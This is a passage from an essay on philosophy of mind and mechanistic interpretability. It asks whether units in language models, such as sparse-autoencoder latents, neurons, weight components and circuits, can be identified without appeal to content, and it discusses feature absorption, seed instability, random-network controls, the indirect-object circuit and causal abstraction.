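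They also prove that the loss keeps decreasing as absorption goes from none to full. If δ is the fraction of the L direction that the "lion" latent has absorbed, the penalty at "lion" is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. Their proof allows the merged direction to be longer than one. If we rescale it to length one, the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ increases, but only to 1.41.

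To test whether training produces this, they built a toy model with four features in a space of 50 dimensions. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When they changed the data so that feature B occurred only together with feature A, B's latent absorbed A's direction, and A's latent stopped responding whenever both were present. The effect was weaker when B occurred without A 5 per cent of the time. A's latent then still responded when both were present, but with a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

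In Gemma, one autoencoder latent seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as much along the probe's S direction as the main S latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. This effect, called absorption, appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider or sparser autoencoders.

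*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes latents like "starts with L, except lion" as "gerrymandered", which implies that they fail to meet some standard. If that standard comes only from our concepts and not from the network, such a latent is an odd unit but not a mistaken one.

Chanin and colleagues have some evidence that the standard comes from the network. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than removing any other latent did. Removing only the part of the latent outside the S direction had no significant effect. So the model appears to use one direction for the spelling of "short" and of other S words, and the autoencoder divides that direction between two latents. This causal fact can be stated without mentioning letters. However, the researchers found the direction with a probe trained on letters,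 and they measured the effect by how strongly the model preferred the right letter to the wrong ones. At least in this experiment, then, they needed content to discover the misfit, although the misfit itself is not a matter of content.

### Starting from weights

A commenter on *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* thought "feature" had another ambiguity, subtler than the one between vehicle and content. The word can mean something identified by its local statistics or something identified by its effect on the whole computation. The standard sparse autoencoder finds features in the first sense, because its loss does not depend on what the rest of the network does with an activation. Parameter decomposition tries to improve on this by dividing up the weights.

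Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A piece uvᵀ measures how much of the direction v the incoming vector contains, and writes that amount of the direction u. Pieces from different matrices can also be combined into larger components. The training procedure looks for components that satisfy four criteria:

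- They add up to the network's original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for any particular input.
- The ones that matter are enough to produce the network's output, whichever of the others one removes.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The procedure enforces the removal criterion by searching for the removals that would do the most damage. None of the criteria refers to meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is, except that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input.

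*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the method, derives its objective from the principle of minimum description length. The best decomposition minimises the total complexity, in bits, of the components that the network uses on an input. A setting called α determines the penalty for a component's complexity. If α is zero, there is no penalty, all the components merge, and the decomposition is the original network.

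Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They interpreted the pieces only after the decomposition, and found many of them easy to understand. For example, one pair in an attention layer works together to detect "it" followed by certain forms of "to be". They then traced how pieces interact in behaviours such as choosing between "his" and "her" or closing a bracket. They had selected these behaviours by content, so the choice of what to trace depended on semantic interpretation.

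They report less splitting than with methods that decompose activations. But their criteria, as stated, do not seem to rule out absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with L" and n the direction for "lion", and suppose that a weight matrix writes p when it reads s and q when it reads n. There are at least two ways to divide this matrix into pieces:

W = psᵀ + qnᵀ

W = p(s − n)ᵀ + (p + q)nᵀ

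Multiplying out the second line gives the first, so both add up to the original weights. At "lion" the incoming vector is s + n. In the first version both pieces are needed, one to write p and the other to write q. In the second, the piece that reads s − n gives zero, and the other writes p + q by itself. The absorbed version needs one piece for "lion" instead of two, so a preference for few pieces favours it. This is a small linear example, and in a real network other inputs and the non-linear steps may give a reason to prefer the tidy version. Still, the example suggests that moving from activations to weights does not guarantee units that match our concepts.

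### A check of each method, stage by stage

Content can affect the result of a method at several points even if it appears nowhere in the objective.

| Stage | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples chosen and labelled by concept | Activations on unlabelled text | Weights, and unlabelled text to test which ones matter |
| Objective | Predict the label | Rebuild activations with few active latents | Rebuild weights and output with few, simple components |
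| Settings | Often tuned for accuracy on labelled examples | Width and sparsity, which one can tune with or without reference to concepts | Number of components and price of complexity, which one can tune with or without reference to concepts |
| Evaluation | Accuracy on new labelled examples | Reconstruction error needs no content, but absorption scores do | Tests of removal need no content, but ratings of interpretability do |
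| Label | Fixed at the start | Added afterwards | Added afterwards |

A researcher who trains an autoencoder without labels still has to choose the texts, and her choice affects which units she finds. An autoencoder trained on texts without French is unlikely to develop a latent for French grammar, and a weight decomposition run on the same texts might treat the weights for French as unnecessary. But she chooses the texts by considering what they are about, without needing a view about what any internal state is about.

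An autoencoder's settings can bring concepts in less visibly. In the Gemma autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents when about 25 to 50 latents were active at a time in the first half of the network, and about 50 to 100 in the second half. They warned against treating these figures as an optimum, partly because the results varied by letter. A developer who ignored the warning would be using knowledge of the alphabet to set the sparsity, and all the latents would then depend on that choice, including those that have nothing to do with spelling.

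Semantic concepts also enter when features are evaluated. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that the absorption score is computed by choosing a concept, finding the latent most responsible for it, and looking for cases where that latent fails to fire. If a latent for "starts with S" fires on seven S words out of ten and other latents cover the remaining three, the score is 30 per cent, and a lower score is better. Every step after the first uses the chosen concept as the standard. Chanin and colleagues' own measure also involves cutoffs that they set after looking at the data by hand. These choices do no harm when the aim is to test whether latents match concepts. But if developers use such scores to decide which kind of autoencoder to train next, the concepts help determine which units they get.

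If sparsity is a proxy for interpretability, researchers use it as a training objective partly because it tends to yield units that people can read. They are then selecting a method by the content of its results, much as they might select a single latent. This is weaker than constitutive dependence, because one can run the training and define every resulting latent without understanding any of them. But it makes the success of sparse autoencoders at finding readable units poor evidence that networks are naturally made of such units, since a method that found unreadable ones would probably have attracted fewer users.

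### Typing a latent by its causes and effects

Once researchers have a latent, they usually describe it by the inputs that activate it and by what changes when they remove or strengthen it. This resembles Stich's fat syntax, and in principle they could give the whole description without attributing content to the latent.

But Stich defines types by their roles, so any state with the right role belongs to the type. A latent is defined by a pair of vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and researchers discover its role afterwards. The vectors and the role can stop matching if the network keeps learning. Masip and colleagues describe how training on a new task can rotate the direction that encodes a feature such as "yellow", while a later part of the network still reads the old direction. Yellow inputs now cause activity along the new direction, but the old direction still has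 the old effects. A rule based on vectors would pick the old direction as the same state, and a rule based on what causes the activity would pick the new one. Under fat syntax, it might be that nothing in the network quite has the old role any more.

A latent is also not a step in the network's own computation. Gemma never calculates the value of the S latent, and the latent fails to activate on "short" because of a gap in the autoencoder, not because anything in Gemma switches off. A list of the inputs that activate the latent therefore partly describes the autoencoder rather than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues make a related objection to methods that replace a network's layers with simpler functions. Those functions differ in form from the network's own, so they are hard to relate to the weights that do the computing.

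Latents also lack the kind of structure, as in "if P then Q", that made Stich's types syntactic. A latent has a direction and a strength, and the decoder just adds latents together. They may well take part in something like inference later in the network, but the loss doesn't require it.

In practice, researchers also seldom give the full causal description that fat syntax calls for. They tend to look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, and Chanin and colleagues warn that this can mislead. Someone who read only the strongest examples of the S latent would call it "starts with S" and would not learn that it fails to activate on "short". A complete list of its causes would omit "short", but a reader would notice the omission only if they expected the word to be there, and the only reason to expect it is that it starts with S.

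## Whether criteria without content pick out the same units each time

Researchers can define a sparse autoencoder's latents without content, but the latents may reflect the autoencoder as much as the network, as the S latent's failure to fire on "short" did in Gemma. A researcher can check for this without using content. Repeating the procedure on the same network should produce the same units. Applying it to a network that has learned nothing should not produce units that look just like those from a trained network. And if two networks have learned the same thing, she should be able to match a unit in one with a unit in the other. Otherwise "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" names a kind of unit that can occur in only one model.

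If criteria without content fail to pick out the same units each time, that would seem to support Stich's opponents. But to show that identifying states constitutively depends on content, they must also show that content would narrow the choice of units. The same experiments provide evidence on this.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder's matrices start out filled with random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the seed. Two runs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B, had 30 per cent of their latents in common.

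The same thing happened in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. The ReLU design with an L1 penalty was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and not a list of the features the model really uses.

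*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and described the training runs as robust, but two autoencoders can rebuild the activations equally well with different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million samples, concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

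The 30 per cent figure counts every latent equally, but the important ones reappear across runs much more often than the rest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones were rarely active, responded to the surface form of the text, and made little difference individually.

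Gerasimov and colleagues did not dismiss the unstable latents as noise. In a synthetic model where they knew the true features, autoencoders could find the right subspace and still divide it up differently each time. Suppose that some activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. One autoencoder learns three directions in that plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can rebuild any point on the circle by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. The average penalty is the same for both, because one set is the other rotated. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5 (1 would mean that they were identical). A researcher who requires a cosine of 0.7 to count two latents as the same will conclude that the two runs share none of these latents, although they found the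 same plane.

In this case the formal facts determine the plane but leave the directions inside it open. A researcher could treat the plane itself as the unit, and Joshi and colleagues, who define a feature as any subspace, would already count it as a feature. Using content to choose among the directions would be artificial. If the circle stood for hues, she might prefer directions for red, green and blue because she has words for them, but no hue is special in this network.

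### How large a unit should be

Changing the number of latents also changes the units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. In one experiment, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a latent that the smaller one already had. Others improved its reconstruction when added, so its list of features was incomplete.

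Using the largest autoencoder available may not identify canonical units. In the other experiment, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, and found that latents from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advised researchers either to look for canonical units by another method or to choose a size that suits the task.

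A formal criterion can determine whether Einstein should have one latent or three, but the answer depends on the text. Suppose a dictionary has 1,024 latents, so that naming one takes 10 bits. Describing a mention of Einstein takes 30 bits with three latents and about 10 with a dedicated one, a saving of 20 bits per mention. Storing the dedicated latent's direction takes 16,000 bits if it consists of 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, so adding the latent shortens the total description only after 800 mentions. The shortest description of a model's activity therefore uses one latent for a library of physics biographies and three for a collection of recipes, although the model is the same in both cases.

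Requiring units to be meaningful does not settle the choice between one unit for "Einstein" and separate units for "scientist" and "famous person" either, because all three are clear concepts.

### A network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. They used Pythia models in a wide range of sizes and randomised them in several ways.

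Heap and colleagues scored the latents using automated interpretability. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict whether the latent will be active on other passages, and the score measures how often the predictions are right. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as latents from the trained ones, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both with similar accuracy. Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely compare their results with a randomised model and measure how abstract the latents are.

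An untrained language model still gives each word its own vector, and its random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can therefore recover from the model's activations a latent that is active on the word "bank", and "fires on the word bank" describes that latent accurately. The regularity comes from the text, and the network only passes it on.

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some directions or activation patterns fixed at random values performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing. On synthetic data with known features, the trained autoencoders recovered only about a tenth of the features, though they reproduced most of the variation in the data.

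These results are a problem for defining units without content, because a low reconstruction error evidently does not show that the units belong to the trained network. They are at least as much of a problem for using content to identify units, because random networks also pass the automated scoring, which tests whether people and language models can say what a latent responds to. A causal test, which needs no content, looks more promising. Removing a latent that a trained model relies on makes its predictions measurably worse, but a random model already predicts text no better than chance, so it has no ability to lose when a latent is removed.

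### Whether single neurons do better

Neurons pass the repetition check automatically, because the network's architecture defines them. The dispute is over whether they are good units, and the case in their favour became much stronger in late 2026.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. When he retrained an improved version of the image model InceptionV1 on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars, so neurons, like latents, become more specific as the number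 of units increases.

Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on a judgement about concepts. He says the figure changes with what one views as "one thing", for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one, and with how far into the weak activations one looks. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as a single job with an offshoot, though a stricter judge could count two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still seem to have more than one meaning.

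Results for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, show how much the judgement matters. In 2023 Cammarata and others could interpret 1.7 per cent of its neurons. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The network had not changed, but he used better tools, looked harder and applied a different standard, and it is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes his remark that polysemanticity, or having several unrelated meanings, is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". If so, saying that a neuron has one meaning is also often more a claim about the observer.

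*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron does instead of what activates it. An MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two prompts with nothing obvious in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", although an automated description of what activates it does not mention the name. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

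A researcher could state part of this without any concepts, since a neuron's output vector is the same list of numbers every time. But every neuron has a fixed output vector, even in an untrained network, so this does not distinguish clean units from messy ones. To do that, Shone and Dunlap had to translate the vectors into words and decide which words were unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closest to a test without content. It accepts that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, so it classifies neurons mainly by their computational functions and only secondarily by the similarity of the texts that activate them. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output, and grouped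 these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each input raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

Stich would recognise a mode as something like a type in fat syntax, and someone could compute the groups from the connections alone. The evaluation still relies on content, however, because Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron in ordinary language. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with random text as the comparison. Having a short English description is a semantic virtue, and a network could have good units without it.

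In practice people also choose among neurons by what they are about. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* points out that neurons need no extra training or labels, but Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for safety work by reading the passages that activated each one most, descriptions of it, and the words its output favours. Their selection therefore depended on interpretation, though a neuron's position in the network still defines it.

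### Matching the states of two networks

Neurons are much harder to pick out consistently across two networks than within one. Suppose a layer computes 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(y), with one neuron for x and another for y. The two neurons can be listed in either order, as long as the weights that read from each neuron move with it. A layer of 512 neurons, like the one that adds modulo 113, can be listed in 512! orders, a number with more than a thousand digits, and the network computes the same function in all of them. So a neuron's index, like a residual-stream coordinate, does not carry over between networks, and a researcher has to match neurons by what they do.

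In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran the same 100 million tokens of text through five models that differed only in their training seed, and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were consistently active on the same inputs. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had such partners, and those that did usually had a clear interpretation. The matching used only correlations between activations, so neurons did not have to be interpretable to be matched.

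The other approach is to compare whole patterns of activity. Suppose that two networks receive the same three pictures. One has two neurons in the relevant layer and the other has three:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 7, 1) |
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, 7, 1) |
| car | (5, 3) | (3, 7, 5) |

The two networks can't be compared neuron by neuron until someone pairs up their neurons, and one of B's neurons has no partner. But the distances between the states are the same in both networks. The cat state is 1 unit from the dog state and 5 units from the car state, and the dog and car states are about 4.47 units apart. Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing networks by these distances in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained networks with different numbers of hidden neurons and different input encodings to categorise colours, and found similar patterns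 of distances in the hidden layers.

Laakso and Cottrell wanted to settle an argument about content. Paul Churchland had proposed that a mental state's content depends on its position in a space of possible neural activity, so that two people mean similar things if their states have similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions can only be compared if the two spaces have the same dimensions. To say that they do, we would apparently have to know what each dimension represents. The theory would then rely on the notion of sameness of content that it was meant to explain. In *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity* (1998), Churchland answered with Laakso and Cottrell's method, which compares distances within one space with distances within another, whatever the dimensions represent and however many there are.

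The answer deals with the objection about dimensions, but it doesn't give Churchland everything he wanted. Two networks could have identical distances between their states even if one arranged musical pitches in a line and the other arranged temperatures. Matching distances therefore show that two states have the same place in a structure, but not that they have the same content, so the distinction Fodor and Lepore were defending survives. The result still helps anyone who wants to classify states without content, and it suits Stich's purposes better than Churchland's.

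Comparing two networks also requires deciding which state in one to compare with which state in the other. In the table, the rows are paired because both networks saw the same pictures. Without that pairing, distances may not be enough to match the states. On one of the circles that the modular addition network uses, the 113 numbers are evenly spaced, so any of 113 rotations, with or without a reflection, preserves every distance. The circle can therefore be matched to an identical one in another network in 226 equally good ways. Pairing states by input removes the ambiguity, and if both networks receive exactly the same text, the pairing only requires matching strings.

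Huh, Cheung and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), compared image models with language models by pairing pictures with their captions. They found that better language models arranged the captions in a way that more closely matched how image models arranged the pictures. A picture of a dog and the caption "a dog on a beach" have no physical form in common, and they are paired because they are about the same scene. Content therefore helps to determine which states correspond, but it is the content of the inputs, and the researchers did not need a prior view about what any internal state represents.

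Similar methods work on latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues paired latents from different models by how closely their activations matched on the same text. They found that the geometry of the paired directions was much more alike than random pairing would produce. This does not contradict the low overlap between seeds, because two sets of latents can have a similar overall geometry even if they differ in many individual latents.

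Nicholas Shea drew another conclusion from the early comparisons. In *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007), he proposed that in some networks the vehicles of content are clusters in the space of hidden activity, not individual neurons or individual patterns. A computer can find clusters from distances alone, but Shea chose them because attributing content to them vindicates the usual explanation of how some classifying networks generalise correctly to new samples. This is dependence in selection for a whole kind of unit, since each cluster can be defined without mentioning content, but we pick out clusters as vehicles because their content helps explain this generalisation.

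### Missing units or several correct divisions

This instability could mean that networks have true units and current methods fail to find them. Synthetic experiments show that this is possible, because autoencoders miss many of the features even when researchers have built them in and know the correct answer. Absorption also supports this reading, since an autoencoder's penalty can favor a worse division into units.

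Williams and colleagues favour the other reading, that a network, like a body, has no single true division. A researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may need different units from one who wants to know how it generalises, and understanding the model may take several divisions that cut across one another. Williams and colleagues also think that stating assumptions about how to divide a network helps researchers tell real obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme.

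Their account fits differences in autoencoder size well. An Einstein latent and its three parts are related somewhat like an organ and its tissues, and nobody has to choose between them once and for all. The account fits differences in seed less well, because two autoencoders that differ only in seed have the same size, data and purpose. If two anatomists dissected the same body by the same method and agreed on only 30 per cent of the organs, we would suspect that the method was faulty or that many of the boundaries were arbitrary, rather than accept both divisions as legitimate.

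The plane example suggests that some boundaries are arbitrary and that this need not matter much. Joshi and colleagues describe such cases using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and a magnet is needed to distinguish them. Similarly, new interventions may separate decompositions that now seem equally good. If no possible intervention would separate them, the facts about the network are whatever those decompositions have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across runs, even if that is a larger structure than the one the researcher started with.

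Agreement between runs is not enough to show that a method has found the network's own units, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most, normally gives the same axes on every run, but few people think those axes are the network's own units. Better evidence would be agreement between methods with different assumptions, such as sparse autoencoders, weight decompositions and grouping neurons by their connections, especially if the units they agreed on also had the largest effects on the network's behaviour.

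Supplying more information can also make the units more definite. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. They give a proof that, under its assumptions, this training recovers whatever varied, except for the order and scale of the units. If the pairs differ in sentiment, the autoencoder recovers sentiment, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. A researcher who picks pairs that differ in sentiment depends on content only for discovery, as with the three-neuron cat direction.

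Formal criteria often allow several divisions of a network, but this gives Stich's opponents less support than they need, because semantic criteria often fail to settle the choice too. Meaningful labels fit units in random networks, fit a unit for Einstein as well as the units it splits into, and do not favour any direction around an evenly filled circle. Content narrows the choice mainly when the purpose is itself about content. For example, someone who wants to know when a model is lying has a reason to prefer a division in which one unit tracks lying, even though a division that spreads this information across a hundred units could describe the network just as accurately.

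## Circuits, algorithms and the mapping between them

Researchers who look for circuits usually start with something a model does, describe it by what the text means, and look for the part of the network responsible. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for mechanisms in other sciences begins in much the same way, by picking out a phenomenon to explain. The search therefore starts with content, but whether content is still part of the result depends on how the researcher defines the circuit and how she decides that the network carries out one procedure and not another.

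### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They chose this task because it is "linguistically meaningful" and because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

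A language model gives a score to every possible next token. Wang and colleagues measured success by subtracting the score for John from the score for Mary. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the score for Mary was higher 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reused the task partly because success on it is easy to score, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model, so accuracy evidently depends on the prompts and the scoring.

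Wang and colleagues also needed sentences that gave the model no reason to prefer either name, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". To test whether a head mattered, they ran the model on an original sentence, replaced the head's output along a chosen path with its output on the matching three-name sentence, and recorded how far Mary's lead fell. Working backwards from the model's output, they found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer a final group away from the repeated name, and the final group copies the name it attends to. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87 per cent of Mary's lead.

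The contrasting sentences helped determine which heads belong to the circuit. Both sets of sentences end where a name should come next, so a head that signals only that a name is due will have much the same output on both. Replacing its real output with its average output therefore makes little difference, and the head does not show up as important. It might have shown up as important if the contrast had been random text. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of such replacements vary with how the researcher alters the input and with the measure of success.

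The researchers therefore relied on content to discover and select the circuit. But a program could check the finished circuit without interpreting the sentences. The two sets of sentences are lists of strings, and the measure of success is a difference between two numbers. Each node of the circuit is a head at a certain position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues name these positions grammatically, for instance as the second mention of the subject, but they built the sentences from 15 templates, so a program could find each position by counting. If we define the circuit as these heads, assessed on these lists by this measure, content is not part of the definition, though it explains why the researchers chose the lists.

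The circuit also seems to respond to something simpler than the grammar of the task. Wang and colleagues tested the model on passages that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to the store, a second sentence mentions Mary again, and in the last John gives some milk to somebody. The right answer is still Mary, but the model preferred John 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent on the ordinary sentences. Two of the heads that detect repetition also do so in sequences of random tokens. They apparently track whether a string has occurred before, which happens to distinguish the subject from the indirect object in the original sentences.

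The case is different if "the indirect-object circuit" names a kind of circuit that other models might also have. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output, but not all of these attended to the two names as the heads in GPT-2 small did. Calling both mechanisms indirect-object circuits groups them by their task, which is hard to describe without mentioning meaning or grammar.

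Even within GPT-2 small, it is not entirely clear which heads belong to the circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name, Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model as differently as possible. For some sets the difference reached 87 per cent of the original lead, and the heads in these sets usually came from several groups. Joshi and colleagues say that such experiments show how removing certain parts affects the model's output on certain prompts, which is not enough to locate the behaviour in those parts alone.

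### Agreement under intervention

Wang and colleagues described the model's procedure in English as three steps and matched groups of heads to the steps. To test such a match exactly, we need a definition of when a network carries out a procedure, and many interpretability researchers use causal abstraction. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are lists of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others.

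Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. One function, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network, such as fixing a neuron's activation, into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

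We can get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm in two ways. We can run the altered network and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the altered algorithm. Both must always give the same state. Changing nothing also counts as an intervention, so ordinary runs must agree as well. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and gives the example of assembly code, which describes precisely, but in less detail, what a computer's hardware does to bits of memory.

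As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this kind of agreement does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a function that computes the variable's value from the group's activations.

Neither definition refers to what a variable is about. They come close to Stich's requirement that causal relations among states mirror formal relations among formulas, except that an interpretability researcher can carry out the interventions.

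### An equality network worked by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the definition with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the same relation holds within each pair. The answer is yes if both pairs match, and also if neither does. One algorithm for this takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and has two inner variables:

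B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0

C = 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0 (no)

The paper pairs this algorithm with a small network that has two layers of four neurons between its inputs, x₁ to x₄, and its output, y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

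y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. The 16 possible inputs fall into four cases:

| Case | Example input | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Only the second matches | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Only the first matches | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
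| Neither matches | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The last two weights have to be negative. In the bottom row, g₃ and g₄ contribute −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. With weights of +0.99, the output would be 1.98, and the network's answer would be no where the algorithm's is yes. The network also relies on its inputs being 0 or 1. With arbitrary numbers, it would be wrong whenever neither pair matched and the difference within one pair was more than 199 times the difference within the other.

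So the network gives the right answers, but the algorithm is an abstraction of it only if interventions on the two also have matching effects. Let B₁ correspond to the neurons h₁ and h₂, with the value 1 if their activations are equal and 0 if they are not. Let B₂ correspond to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The g neurons are unassigned. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, both B₁ and B₂ are 0. Replacing the activations of h₁ and h₂ with the ones they have when the first pair matches, 0 and 0, puts the h neurons at 0, 0, 0, 1, as in the third row, and changes the network's answer from yes to no. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0, which also changes the answer from yes to no. The network and the algorithm agree on the other replacements too.

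The function for B₁ has to be undefined for some activations. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, they would be equal, so the function would give B₁ the value 1, but the g neurons would respond as if the first pair differed. Leaving the function undefined there affects no actual input, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive.

In this network, the causal facts determine which activations count as the same type of state. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the first two neurons are physically different, but every later neuron uses only the sum of the two neurons' values, so exchanging one activation for the other changes nothing downstream. A researcher could therefore discover that the network has two relevant types of state here by tracing causes and effects, without using the idea of two objects being the same. She would need that idea to say what the states are about.

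### Rotating the activations first

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons. When several variables are spread over the same neurons, no division of the neurons into groups will separate them. A researcher can instead apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, and divide up that list.

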